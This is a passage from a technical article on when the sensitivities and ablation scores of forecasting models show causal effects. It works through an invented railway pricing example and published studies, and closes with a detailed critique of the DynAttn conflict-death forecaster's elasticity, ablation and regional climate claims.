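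In both models, the storm was most sensitive to the same narrow band of moist air west of Portugal. The sensitivity patterns for temperature and wind were also very similar, although the AI model's were coarser and had lower peaks. The researchers then used the sensitivities to build a realistic disturbance, which they added to the starting conditions in one run and subtracted in another. Wind energy rose by up to 70 m²/s² in one run and fell by up to 70 m²/s² in the other. This symmetry suggests that a gradient is a fair guide to disturbances of that size. Moving the disturbance 20 degrees west, to an area of low sensitivity, had little or no effect.

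The comparison also revealed failures. The AI model responded to conditions high in the atmosphere, and the researchers know of no physical explanation for this response. Its heavy reliance on geopotential, a measure of the height of pressure levels, partly masked the influence of other variables. When the disturbance strengthened the winds, surface pressure changed less in the AI model than in the physics-based model.

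The agreement is encouraging but comes from a visual comparison of a single storm, Xynthia. The two models used different starting data, grids and variables, so the researchers call their comparison purely qualitative. The storm was also in the AI model's training data, though it made up only 0.01 per cent of the samples.

According to Higgs and colleagues, Tian and colleagues (2026) later found larger errors when they computed exact gradients for two other AI models and compared them with a conventional weather model. GraphCast, which is purely data-driven, overestimated the effect of moisture by a factor of about ten. Its gradients also lacked the expected influence from upstream and kept a false sensitivity where the disturbance started. NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with learned parts, had noisy sensitivities across vertical levels. The gradients were calculated correctly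 in both cases, so the errors lay in what the models had learned. A sensitivity map can have a plausible pattern and still be wrong by a factor of ten, so the comparison with physics has to cover the size of the response as well as its location.

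## Deciding whether the result says anything about causes

An elasticity can be stable and correctly computed and still have the opposite sign to the real effect. Railway operators, for example, charge more for trains they expect to fill. High prices and high sales therefore occur together in their records, even though a higher price puts customers off. A model that predicts more sales when the price is high forecasts better because the price reflects what the operator expects.

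### Why the wrong sign can forecast best

On an invented railway, daily ticket sales follow the rule

sales = 150 − price + 30 × b

Each extra euro loses one sale. The term b measures how busy the day would be at a fixed price. It has a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, and the operator can judge it from experience, but it does not appear in the data. The operator sets

price = 50 + 10 × b + v

where v follows energy costs, has a mean of 0 and an SD of 5 euros, and is unrelated to b. An analyst who has the prices but not b could use any of these forecasters:

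| Forecaster | Change in forecast per extra euro | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 150 − price | −1 | 900 |
| 100 every day | 0 | 425 |
| 30 + 1.4 × price | +1.4 | 180 |

The forecaster with the true price effect has a larger error than all the others, even the one that ignores the price. Training would produce the last forecaster, whose price elasticity at 50 euros is +0.7, while the true elasticity is −0.5. If the operator raised the price by 30 per cent to 65 euros and nothing else changed, sales would fall from 100 to 85, but this forecaster predicts 121.

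The cause is confounding, because b moves both the price and the sales. For a straight-line forecaster, a formula gives the size of the error:

learned slope = true effect + effect of b × covariance(b, price) / variance(price)

Here the formula gives −1 + 30 × 10/125 = 1.4. The result does not depend on the number of observations, so more data from the same operator would only make the estimate of 1.4 more precise.

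Hong and colleagues found this in simulated sales of facial tissues in 731 stores. The retailer offered deeper discounts when demand was high, so the confounding exaggerated the effect of price instead of reversing it. With more data, the models' forecasts generally improved, but their predictions of how sales respond to a price change did not. When prices did not depend on hidden demand, more data generally improved both.

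### When an elasticity equals an effect

An elasticity equals a causal effect only under five conditions. The data can't confirm all of them, so interpreting an elasticity causally also requires knowing how people set the predictor.

A causal reading requires that no unobserved factor influences both the predictor and the target. If b were an input, the best forecaster would be 150 − price + 30 × b, whose price coefficient is the true effect, −1. Setting prices at random would also solve the problem, because b could not then influence them.

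The forecaster must also use the common causes it receives. Bai tested this on simulated data with a true effect of 1. He gave each model one history in which a common cause drove both the control and the outcome, and another in which the control was random, then compared the two estimated effects. The difference, which he calls the confounding gap, is zero for a model that estimates the effect correctly. With the common cause hidden, the average gap was 0.77 for Chronos-2 and 0.62 for TiRex-2, another pre-trained forecaster. Bai then supplied the common cause's past and future values, which is enough for an ordinary regression to close the gap. The gap fell only to 0.40 for Chronos-2 and rose to 0.77 for TiRex-2.

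The predictor must also vary for reasons unrelated to the common causes. On the invented railway, only energy costs change the price in this way. If they never changed, the price would always equal 50 + 10 × b, and the forecasters 150 − price + 30 × b and 100 + 20 × b would give identical forecasts, so no one could tell from the data which has the right price effect.

Training must not bias the response, but the usual penalty on large weights can. Suppose b is an input, and the analyst adds a penalty to the mean squared error equal to 0.2 times the sum of the squared weights on the standardised inputs. Because price and b are correlated, the penalty shifts some of b's influence onto price. The price response changes from −1 to +0.125 sales per euro, yet the forecasts still explain 90 per cent of the variance in sales. This regularisation bias can reverse a sign even when no common cause is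 missing.

Finally, no other input can carry part of the price's effect. Past sales are usually an input, and past prices influenced them. If an analyst raises the price over the whole window but leaves the recorded sales unchanged, the model receives high prices paired with sales made at lower ones, and it can forecast as if demand were strong. To estimate the effect of a lasting price change, the analyst has to leave out any sales recorded after the change begins.

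### The rail study

In *Training and Evaluating Causal Forecasting Models for Time-Series*, Crasson, Nabet and Lécuyer (2024) found reversed signs in real railway data. Each series records the price and daily sales of one train until departure. They used about 300,000 series for training and about 100,000 each for validation and testing. The inputs included the stations, the departure time, the weekday and the number of days left.

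The researchers trained two ordinary forecasters. One was already in commercial use and used LightGBM, a program that combines many decision trees. The other was a modified Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), a neural forecasting network. Both forecast demand for an example train quite accurately at the actual prices, but both forecast more demand when the researchers raised all its prices by 30 per cent. Across the test set, the researchers moved each price to the next possible one and found that price had a positive effect on forecast demand in 13 per cent of cases for LightGBM and 28 per cent for the TFT.

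To correct this, they used orthogonal training, which divides the work among three models:

1. One predicts demand without knowing the current price.
2. Another predicts the price itself.
3. The last learns how the error of the demand prediction depends on the error of the price prediction.

Suppose the models predict a price of 60 euros and 100 sales, but the operator charges 65 euros and sells 95 tickets. The price was 5 euros higher than predicted and sales were 5 lower, which suggests an effect of −1 sale per euro. The final forecast is the predicted demand plus this effect times the difference between the actual and predicted price.

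The researchers fitted the first two models on one half of the data and the effect model on the other half. Moderate errors in the first two models then distort the estimated effect only slightly, which reduces regularisation bias. The researchers also withheld from the causal models any past prices and sales recorded after a cut-off date, because those prices reflect what the operator had learned about demand. The method still assumes that the data contain every common cause. Crasson and colleagues acknowledge that prices for each kind of train vary only around a typical level, so the data provide little evidence about the effect of very different prices.

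#### A test set of price effects

Nobody can observe the same train at two prices on the same day, so the researchers estimated the true effects from moments when a price changed. They used the roughly 70 per cent of price changes that had at least three time steps of constant price on either side. For each change, they removed the usual weekday pattern, fitted one line to the sales before it and another to the sales after it, and took the gap between the lines at the moment of the change as the effect.

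This method, called regression discontinuity, assumes that demand would have moved smoothly through that moment if the price had stayed the same. It doesn't require a complete list of common causes, but it fails if the operator changed the price because demand had just jumped. Its estimates are also noisy because they use so few points.

The table compares the models by root mean squared error (RMSE) and mean absolute error (MAE), on an anonymised scale. The iTransformer is another neural forecaster. The linear versions assume that every extra unit of price has the same effect for a given train and day, while the other versions estimate a separate effect for each price level or price step.

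| Model | Forecast RMSE | Effect RMSE | Effect MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.687 | 0.216 | 0.139 |
| Ordinary TFT | 0.704 | 0.191 | 0.126 |
| Causal TFT, linear | 0.722 | 0.122 | 0.127 |
| Causal TFT, price steps | 0.719 | 0.182 | 0.124 |
| Causal TFT, price levels | 0.724 | 0.187 | 0.128 |
| Causal iTransformer, linear | 0.750 | 0.120 | 0.126 |

The ordinary models forecast better, as expected, because they can use the price as a clue to demand. When estimating effects, the linear causal TFT has an RMSE 36 per cent lower than the ordinary TFT's, but their MAEs are almost the same.

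The figures for the linear versions are also inconsistent. An RMSE can't be lower than the MAE for the same cases, because squaring gives large errors more weight, but it is lower for both linear models (0.122 against 0.127, and 0.120 against 0.126). Either the two columns use different cases or scales, or some of the figures are wrong. The 36 per cent gain depends on these figures. Without the linear versions, the best causal model improves the effect RMSE by only about 5 per cent.

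The signs of the price effects are better evidence that orthogonal training helped. Crasson and colleagues report that the causal TFT predicted fewer and smaller positive price effects and forecast lower demand for the example train after the price rise.

They also tested the method on hospital records, where the target was blood pressure and the treatments were ventilation and drugs that raise blood pressure. For the next hour, the best causal version had an effect RMSE of 2.86, compared with 2.91 for the ordinary TFT. The results varied by about 0.1 between seeds, so a difference of 0.05 doesn't establish an advantage.

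### Forecasters for changed prices

The online fashion retailer Zalando has used neural forecasts to set discounts since 2019. Kunz, Birr and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning based Forecasting*, report that confounding produced implausible relationships between discount and demand. They therefore built the network so that forecast demand cannot fall as the discount rises, which guarantees the direction of the response but does not ensure that its size is correct.

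Schultz, Stephan and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Forecasting for Pricing*, replaced that constraint with a three-model design similar to the one in the rail study. One model predicts demand, one predicts the discount, and one estimates the price elasticity, which the design forces to be negative. They first tested it on 4,467 simulated articles whose discounts depended on seasonal demand. The mean absolute error of the estimated effects was 25.0, compared with 45.8 for a transformer without the causal design. Without the discount model, the error rose to 89.1.

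They then forecast real sales in Cyber Week, when discounts are unusually large. In one version of the test they removed earlier Cyber Weeks and the weeks around them from the training data, so the large discounts were new to the models. In the other they kept those weeks. The table gives a price-weighted forecast error in per cent:

| Year | New discounts: causal | New discounts: transformer | Familiar discounts: causal | Familiar discounts: transformer |
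|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 63.6 | 63.2 | 61.9 | 57.3 |
| 2020 | 65.9 | 88.1 | 62.5 | 57.4 |
| 2022 | 61.5 | 80.0 | 60.0 | 54.7 |

The causal model did much better with new discounts in two of the three years and worse with familiar ones in all three. A retailer that plans to change its pricing would accept that trade-off. But the test measures forecast accuracy, not the effect of the discount. Advertising and habit also bring in shoppers during Cyber Week, so a model that overstates the effect of discounts could forecast more accurately by accident.

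#### Instruments

Economists often deal with confounding by using an instrument, something that moves the predictor and affects the target only through it. Energy costs are an instrument on the invented railway. But if the analyst simply adds v to the inputs, the forecaster can work out b from the price and v, and the best forecaster becomes

2 × price − 3 × v

It is exactly right every day, yet it predicts two more sales for each extra euro. The analyst should instead predict the price from v and supply the residual r, the part of the price that v doesn't explain. Here r equals 10 × b, and the best forecaster is

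150 − price + 3 × r

This is just as accurate and has the true price effect.

The simulations by Hong and colleagues show the same contrast. TabPFN's error in predicting the response to a price change fell from 0.094 to 0.052 when they supplied the residuals. It rose to 0.193 when they supplied the raw instruments, which is worse than the error of 0.144 from assuming that sales never respond to price. But the raw instruments improved TabPFN's sales forecasts, so an analyst who chose inputs by forecast accuracy could get less accurate estimates of the effect of price.

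They also tried double machine learning, an econometric method that is related to orthogonal training and uses the instruments directly. On the supermarket records for snack crackers, it predicted lower sales after a price rise in every case, but its forecast error was higher than Chronos-2's (0.463 against 0.368). The real records don't show whether the predicted falls were the right size.

### Demand models with built-in elasticities

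*Integrable Elasticity via Neural Demand Potentials* (Heredia and Roncel, 2026) presents a network that predicts the logarithm of sales as a smooth function of the logarithms of prices. The elasticity is the slope of that function, so the analyst can calculate it exactly without shocking the inputs.

They compared the network with ordinary regressions on five beers sold by a US supermarket chain. The network's forecasts explained more of the variance in all five test periods, and its elasticities were steadier than the regressions'. When they retrained both methods on resampled weeks, the median 95 per cent interval for the effect of a beer's price on its own sales was 1.02 wide for the network and 2.68 for the regressions.

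Some of this stability comes from the design. Training starts from an elasticity of about −2 and penalises values outside −5 to 0, and the network's main price term can't be positive. Such constraints narrow the intervals whether or not the elasticities are correct. All the network's own-price elasticities were negative, but so were 99.1 per cent of those from the regressions. The two methods agreed in only 39.9 per cent of cases on whether raising one beer's price increases or decreases another's sales.

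Heredia and Roncel state that their elasticities are not identified causal effects, but they also recommend using them for scenario analysis. Predicting what happens when the shop changes a price is a causal question, and a steady elasticity is not enough to answer it if the prices were confounded.

### Forecasting the result of an action

Simulators can produce two futures from the same starting point, one with an action and one without. Real records lack such pairs. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Spatio-Temporal Forecasting*, built six datasets of simulated pairs for traffic, power and water networks. The actions include changing a traffic signal, disconnecting a power line and closing a pipe. Their forecaster predicts the future without the action, then adds a separate prediction of what the action changes.

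They tested it on actions at locations where the training data contained no actions. It had the lowest overall error on five of the six datasets, by 0.9 to 11.0 per cent, although one of these margins was within the variation between runs. On the sixth, a water network, the models from two of the three training runs predicted almost no response to closing a pipe.

Overall error can hide such a failure because actions clearly affected only 0.5 to 7.3 per cent of the values to be forecast. Xia and colleagues therefore also measured error separately for the affected places. Their forecaster's error there was 17 and 46 per cent lower than the best competitor's on the two traffic datasets, but higher than most competitors' on the water networks.

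Other researchers also test against known effects. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) offers 37,665 forecasting tasks in which the covariate effects are known exactly, and *ActTime* (2026) compares the action effects a model predicts with those from simulators. Bai, who also used synthetic data for testing, continued training existing forecasters on 3,000 synthetic series that included interventions. His best training recipe reduced the confounding gap by 52 to 61 per cent and raised the forecast error by only 1 to 3 per cent.

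### What an ablation shows

An ablation score measures predictive information. The economist Clive Granger formally defined this idea in 1969. One series "Granger-causes" another if its past improves forecasts of the other beyond what the remaining information allows. A retrained ablation on held-out data tests nearly the same thing. Despite the term "Granger-causes", a positive result doesn't establish that the first series affects the second.

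In the invented railway example, when b is not an input, removing the price and retraining raises the mean squared error from 180 to 425. When b is an input, removing the price raises the error by only 25. The price effect is −1 sale per euro in both cases, and we can't tell its size or direction from either increase in error.

A strong cause can even score zero. Suppose the operator raised the price by 30 euros for each unit of b and ignored energy costs. Sales would then be exactly 100 every day, so removing the price would not reduce accuracy, even though each extra euro would still lose a sale. The same can happen with any predictor that people adjust to keep the target steady.

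### Uses that need no causal reading

Both tests remain useful when the causal conditions fail, because many questions about a forecaster are not about causes. The aim of debugging, for example, is to find out what the model does. A positive price elasticity would show the railway that its forecaster has learned the operator's pricing habits, so a program for choosing prices should not rely on the forecaster. An elasticity of exactly zero for a predictor that should matter may point to a broken data feed.

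Decisions about data collection depend on predictive information too. A railway considering whether to buy data on a competitor's prices needs to know whether the data would improve its forecasts, and a retrained ablation on a trial sample estimates that directly. The railway does not need to know whether those prices cause anything, as long as their relationship with what it forecasts lasts.

Monitoring can reveal when the old pricing policy ends. Suppose a new manager stops raising prices on busy days, so that the price is simply 50 + v. The mean squared error of the old forecaster, 30 + 1.4 × price, rises from 180 to 1,044. Replacing the price with its mean of 50 euros raised the error by 245 under the old policy, but lowers it by 119 under the new one. An operator who repeats this ablation every month would see the score turn negative and know that the price no longer carries the information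 the forecaster learned to use.

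## A published case checked step by step: forecasts of conflict deaths

Some conflict-forecasting systems show users the predictors behind each forecast. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) mentions two such systems. CAST, from the data organisation ACLED, identifies the key variables for each prediction, and ConflictForecast, which uses text, lists the topics that raise or lower the predicted risk. Governments and aid agencies may act on these lists, so a wrong list can misdirect money even when the forecast is right.

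*Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, by Stefano Iacus, Haodong Qi, Marcello Carammia and Thomas Juneau, is a good case to check because it applies elasticities and ablations to the same forecaster and prints both formulas. In February 2026, its online record listed only the first version, dated 24 December 2025, and no code from the authors. Anyone checking the results must therefore work from the printed formulas and tables, which may differ from the software.

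### One model for each country or grid cell

DynAttn forecasts how many people will die in organised violence in each of the next 12 months. The death counts come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program and combine deaths from fighting that involves a state, fighting between non-state groups, and attacks on civilians. They run from 1990 to July 2025 and cover 191 countries, as well as 13,110 grid cells about 50 km wide in Africa and part of the Middle East.

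The researchers train a separate model for each country and each cell. A country model uses about 48 months of 123 predictors, including past deaths, deaths nearby, drought indexes, population and health. It has 888,180 parameters but only 415 months of training data, which is more than 2,000 parameters per month.

Most months in most countries have no conflict deaths, and the output layer allows for this:

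forecast = (1 − π) × μ

π is the probability that the month is in a peaceful state in which no deaths can occur, and μ is the expected number of deaths otherwise. With π = 0.8 and μ = 50, the forecast is 10 deaths.

The model multiplies the standardised predictors by trained numbers called gates. A penalty in training pushes the gates towards zero, so that the model relies on fewer predictors. The gates are never negative, and all 12 horizons share them.

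### How much better the forecasts are

The researchers held back the 12 months from August 2024 to July 2025 for testing. At the country level, the R² of DynAttn's forecasts ranged from 0.955 for the first month to 0.897 for the last. The table compares DynAttn's root mean squared error, in deaths, with those of three alternatives: an LSTM (a recurrent neural network), Prophet (a method that fits trends and seasons) and VIEWS (an established early-warning system).

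| Test | DynAttn | LSTM | Prophet | VIEWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, month 1 | 105 | 406 | 239 | 282 |
| Countries, month 7 | 404 | 573 | 901 | 531 |
| Countries, month 12 | 278 | 569 | 305 | 505 |
| Grid cells, month 1 | 4.99 | 8.65 | 11.25 | 10.43 |
| Grid cells, month 7 | 50.11 | 49.97 | 51.31 | 50.05 |
| Grid cells, month 8 | 7.25 | 7.71 | 14.40 | 7.24 |
| Grid cells, month 12 | 10.96 | 14.56 | 12.07 | 14.30 |

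DynAttn had the lowest error for countries in all 12 months. For grid cells it had the lowest error in ten months and narrowly lost in months 7 and 8, although the paper's summary says it won at every horizon. DynENet, a linear method, had ordinary country-level errors in most months, and in month 2 its error of 289 was lower than those of the LSTM, Prophet and VIEWS. But its error was at least 100 million deaths in four other months, and it failed completely on the grid cells. PatchTST failed throughout. Its country-level error was infinite in six months and at least ten billion deaths in the others, which suggests a faulty set-up more than a weak design.

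The error formula averages over places but not over dates, so each horizon is tested on a single month. Because the formula squares each error, the deadliest places get most of the weight. Ukraine had 57,166 deaths in the test year, about 4,800 a month. A model that missed Ukraine by 1,450 deaths and forecast the other 190 countries perfectly would have an error of 105, the same as DynAttn's in month 1. A miss of 3,900 would give an error of 282, the same as that of VIEWS. One country could therefore decide the ranking. Likewise, missing a single cell with about 5,700 deaths would explain why all four models had a grid-level error near 50 in month 7.

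This scoring penalises cautious forecasts heavily. PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute, notes that VIEWS tends to be conservative. VIEWS projected 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine for 2026, although the count for 2025 had already reached 59,600. That projection covers only violence involving a state, whereas DynAttn's target includes all three kinds of violence. If the researchers compared DynAttn with the state-based forecast, VIEWS was at a disadvantage in places such as Mexico, where much of the killing is between criminal groups. But even missing every death in an average month in Mexico would account for only about 5 per cent of VIEWS's squared error in month 1.

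Forecasting each kind of violence separately would avoid the mismatch. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (von der Maase, 2025) does this with a neural network for grid cells. More seriously, the comparison lacks a simple benchmark, such as a model that uses only past deaths, so we can't tell how much of DynAttn's accuracy comes from its other predictors.

### The two formulas and what they produced

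The researchers rank the gates in each model and test only the predictors in the top tenth, about 12 in a country model. With z for the standardised values of one predictor over the whole window, the elasticity is

average of [f(1.1 × z) − f(z)] / (|f(z)| + ε)

and the ablation score is

average of (squared error with the gate at zero − original squared error) / original squared error

The researchers take both averages over a set of anchors. For their chart, they also average over the 12 horizons and divide each country's scores by that country's largest absolute score.

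The countries fall into three groups according to their gates. The first, which includes Russia, Sudan and Israel, has its largest gates mostly on past deaths from state-based violence. The second, which includes Ukraine, Mexico and Rwanda, has large gates on a more varied set of predictors. In the third, nearly all gates are close to zero.

The elasticities were stranger. Ukraine's forecast varied most with life expectancy at birth, and the forecasts for Mexico and Rwanda varied most with industrial water-use efficiency, apparently lagged by 48 months. In the ablations, four predictors scored above 0.4 in Rwanda: two measures of how recently heavy state-based violence had occurred there, state-based deaths five months earlier, and the share of children with stunted growth.

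### A 10 per cent shock of uncertain size

According to the paper, an elasticity gives the percentage change in expected deaths when a predictor rises by 10 per cent. But the formula multiplies standardised values, so the predictor actually moves by a tenth of its distance from its historical mean. The table shows what that does to some illustrative values:

| Predictor | Latest value | Historical mean | SD | After the shock | Change | Change in SDs |
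|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 73 | 70 | 2 | 73.3 | +0.4% | +0.15 |
| Life expectancy after a fall | 68 | 70 | 2 | 67.8 | −0.3% | −0.10 |
| Last month's deaths, in a war | 5,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 5,450 | +9% | +0.30 |
| Last month's deaths, in a lull | 0 | 500 | 1,500 | −50 | Impossible | −0.03 |

A true 10 per cent rise in a life expectancy of 73 years would be 7.3 years, 24 times the 0.3 years in the first row. In the second row, the supposed increase is a decrease, so a reader would get the sign of the effect wrong. In the last row, the model's input is a negative number of deaths.

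These shocks also differ in size between predictors, which makes the ranking unreliable. A series that rises in a straight line over the whole record ends 1.7 SDs above its mean, so the shock moves its latest value by 0.17 SD. The death count in a usually peaceful country stays close to its mean, so the shock hardly changes it. The method therefore favours slow trends over recent violence in quiet periods, and may do the opposite during a war. Life expectancy and water-use efficiency tend to drift in one direction for decades, so their high scores in three countries could partly come from the size of the shock.

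The missing division by 0.10 does not affect the chart because dividing by each country's largest score cancels any common factor, though it does not cancel the effect of the unequal shocks.

Even with the units corrected, the Ukrainian result would be hard to interpret. Official life expectancy is an annual figure, so a model trained only on Ukraine has about 35 different values to learn from, and almost any series that changed around the time of the Russian invasion could help it identify the war years. War deaths also lower life expectancy directly, so the model may have learned a consequence of the war. That would be useful for forecasting but would not show whether better health prevents deaths in battle.

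Dividing by the largest score gives every country with any response one predictor at 1 or −1, even if the shock changed its forecast by a thousandth of a per cent. The chart can show which of the tested predictors moved a country's forecast most, but not whether the movement was large enough to matter.

### Ablation against an artificial month

Closing a gate in a trained model replaces the predictor with its mean, and for deaths the mean can be a very unusual value. In a country with 400 months of peace and a 15-month war that killed 1,000 people a month, the mean is 36 deaths a month, although no month was like that. In peacetime, closing the gate on last month's deaths gives the model an input of 36 deaths, as if there were a small conflict. This false input may make the forecast worse, and the researchers did not retrain the model without the predictor to see how well it could do.

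The ablations also use a different standardisation from training. For training and elasticities, the researchers compute each mean and SD from the history up to the anchor. For ablations, they compute them once from the entire series, which they say is more numerically stable. The two methods can give very different values at an anchor shortly before a large war. If earlier months averaged 50 deaths with an SD of 100, a month with 150 deaths is one SD above the mean. If the later war raises the mean to 500 and the SD to 1,500, the same month is 0.23 SD below the mean, so the trained model's input represents an unusually violent month as a fairly quiet one.

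Both forecast errors in the ablation formula are computed from these altered inputs, so the baseline is not the forecaster whose accuracy the paper reports. The altered inputs also contain information from after the anchor. The two standardisations almost agree for anchors near the end of the record, so the size of the problem depends on which anchors the researchers used.

Dividing by near-zero errors also distorts the results. Such errors are probably common here, because 114 of the 191 countries had no conflict deaths in the test year. The elasticity formula includes a small constant to limit the resulting ratios, but the ablation formula does not.

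Testing only the top tenth of gates leaves about 110 predictors in each country model without a score. Many of the scored predictors overlap. Three of Rwanda's four high scores belong to versions of the same series, state-based deaths, and the test removed each one while the other two remained and could substitute for it. Adding up their scores therefore doesn't show how much the series as a whole contributes.

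### What Rwanda's 0.4 means

The paper interprets the Rwandan scores as a 40 per cent increase in mean squared error when the model loses one of the four predictors. This conflicts with its own description of the chart, in which each score is a share of the country's largest. A score of 0.4 therefore means 40 per cent of Rwanda's highest ablation score, which would be a 2 per cent increase in error if the highest score was a 5 per cent increase, or 200 per cent if it was 500 per cent.

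The same passage discusses elasticities in rescaled values, since it refers to "normalized elasticities close to 1". The Rwandan figure most likely comes from the same scale, in which case the 40 per cent claim has no support. Readers can check the scale on the chart. If the ablation panel is rescaled as described, the strongest predictor in every country with a non-zero score must be at exactly 1 or −1.

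Even an unscaled 0.4 would be an average of monthly percentage changes, so a few months with tiny errors could produce it without the mean squared error rising by 40 per cent.

### Regional claims that rest on the gates

The paper's best-known conclusion is that climate stress amplifies conflict in some regions and drives it in others. The researchers based this on the gates of their models, which they averaged over grid cells in four regions that had more than 100 deaths. They also plotted elasticities and ablations for each region, but their regional discussion relies on the gates.

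A gate is a poor measure of influence, because the next layer of the network multiplies its output by further trained weights. A gate of 0.4 followed by a weight of 1 has the same effect as a gate of 0.2 followed by a weight of 2, so two models with different gates could give identical forecasts. The printed training objective penalises the gates but not those weights, so training can shrink a gate and increase the next layer's weights to compensate. The parameter count also lists an input normalisation not explained in the text, which could undo some of the gates' scaling if it comes after them.

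Taken at face value, the gates still give mixed support to the regional labels. The table uses the 11 climate and growing-season predictors that appear in the printed list for every region:

| Region | Climate stress, according to the paper | Average climate gate | Largest climate gate ÷ largest conflict-history gate | Climate predictors among the ten largest gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Africa (DR Congo, Rwanda, Burundi) | Conditional amplifier | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0 |
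| Middle East (Israel, Lebanon, Syria) | Contextual modifier | 0.12 | 0.74 | 1 |
| Sahel (Nigeria, Burkina Faso, Mali) | Primary driver | 0.11 | 0.86 | 4 |
| Horn of Africa (Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia) | Core driver | 0.18 | 0.74 | 5 |

The last column fits the labels well. But the average climate gate in Central Africa, where climate is labeled secondary, is more than twice its size in the Sahel, where climate is labeled primary. The ratio in the fourth column is the same for the Middle East and the Horn, which have opposite labels. The ranking in the last column also depends on how training happened to divide the influence of past violence among many similar predictors. If training had concentrated that influence in three gates instead of ten, climate predictors would rank higher with no change in their role.

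A gate is the same fixed number in peace and war, so it cannot show that climate is an amplifier, meaning that drought raises the forecast more when there is already violence. To test that claim, an analyst would have to apply the same drought shock at calm and violent anchors and compare how much the forecast changes.

The researchers warn that their findings concern predictive relevance, not causal importance. Yet they also write that environmental stress in the Sahel "acts as a first-order driver of casualty risk", and that rainfall deficits directly shape the movement of armed groups and competition for resources. These are causal claims, and the model provides no evidence for them. One of the climate predictors only marks the growing season. If armed groups move more easily in the dry season, that predictor would improve the forecast whether or not droughts lead to violence. WRI's *Conflict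 Forecast* (2024), a page for a different early-warning tool, begins by cautioning that the tool is not meant to reveal causal relationships and that half of its conflict predictions are false alarms.

The claim that slow structural factors contribute little is similarly weak, because it is based on small gates in the grid-cell models, where most structural predictors never reached the top tenth and so were not tested by ablation. In Central Africa, national agricultural output had a gate of 0.36, the seventh largest and above every climate predictor, but the regional discussion does not mention it. The country-model results count against the claim, since structural factors such as life expectancy, water-use efficiency and child stunting are among the most prominent.

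### Better evidence for the role of recent violence

Independent evidence supports the finding that recent violence dominates. In *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization*, Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025) forecast monthly deaths one month ahead in about 50 countries with frequent violence. They trained random forests on three sets of predictors, tuned the models for each set separately, and retrained them every year from 2018 to 2024. Comparing the three sets amounts to removing whole groups of predictors and retraining the model, which avoids both impossible inputs and the problem of overlapping lags.

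| Predictors | Mean absolute error (log scale) |
|---|---|
| Past deaths only | 0.572 |
| Past deaths and structural factors | 0.571 |
| Structural factors and last year's total deaths | 0.742 |

The structural factors were GDP per head, type of political regime, population and ethnic diversity. Adding them to past deaths reduced the error by 0.2 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Leaving out the monthly deaths raised the error by 30 per cent. The paper calls the model without them "covariates-only", but its predictors include the previous year's total deaths, which was the most important predictor. The 30 per cent therefore understates the value of knowing about past violence.

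The results were similar three and six months ahead. Because the errors are on a log scale, Ukraine can't dominate them as it can in the DynAttn comparison. But the study did not include drought or other climate data, so it can't settle the regional claims. Chadefaux and Schincariol also note that they chose countries where past deaths were likely to be informative. In a country that has been at peace for decades, past deaths don't help predict a first war.

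The two studies differ on which past months matter most. When Chadefaux and Schincariol shuffled predictors, the latest month was the most important and anything more than two months old hardly mattered. In DynAttn's Central African cells, the largest gates are on state-based deaths six and twelve months back, and the latest month is not among those listed. The places and horizons differ, but correlated lags alone could produce such a discrepancy, so neither ranking is good evidence of how long violence takes to recur.

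*Taking time seriously* (Walterskirchen, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) makes it more plausible that a neural forecaster can beat the established systems. It used temporal fusion transformers, which have built-in layers for selecting variables, to forecast conflict deaths. They outperformed benchmarks from an award-winning early-warning system on several measures and in several test periods, whereas DynAttn was tested in only one. The variable weights in these networks can help researchers choose what to test, but like DynAttn's gates they are parts of the model and do not measure how much accuracy depends on a predictor.

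A simpler forecaster may need less explaining. The method in *The geometry of conflict* uses only past deaths, looks for similar patterns in the historical record, and shows users what happened after them. Users can inspect those precedents directly, although the precedents contain no information about drought or health.

### Findings that survive and tests that could settle the rest

The evidence is strongest for the importance of recent violence, because retraining without it produces a large loss in a separate study with a different kind of model. DynAttn's lead over its rivals is credible for the one year tested, but its size depends on a few very violent places. The other findings need new runs:

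| Claim | Status | Test that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Recent violence carries most of the short-term information | Well supported where violence is frequent | Retrain DynAttn without any predictor derived from past deaths |
| DynAttn forecasts better than its rivals | Supported for one year | Start forecasts at several dates, add a benchmark that uses only past deaths, and report errors on a log scale too |
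| Forecasts vary most with life expectancy in Ukraine and water-use efficiency in Mexico and Rwanda | Unreliable, because the shocks are unequal | Raise each raw series by one SD of its recent values, and report the change in deaths |
| Losing one predictor raises Rwanda's error by 40 per cent | Unsupported | Publish the unscaled scores, and divide one mean squared error by the other |
| Structural factors add little | Supported for four standard factors at country level, open for the grid cells | Retrain without all structural predictors |
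| Climate amplifies conflict in Central Africa and drives it in the Sahel | Open as a claim about forecasts, unsupported as a claim about causes | Retrain without all climate predictors in each region, and compare drought shocks in calm and violent months |

The country-level retraining is practical because the models are small. Training four versions (the complete model and three that each leave out one group) with five seeds each would take 1,540 runs for the 77 countries that had deaths in the test year. The unscaled scores would need no new training, since the researchers must have computed them before drawing the chart.
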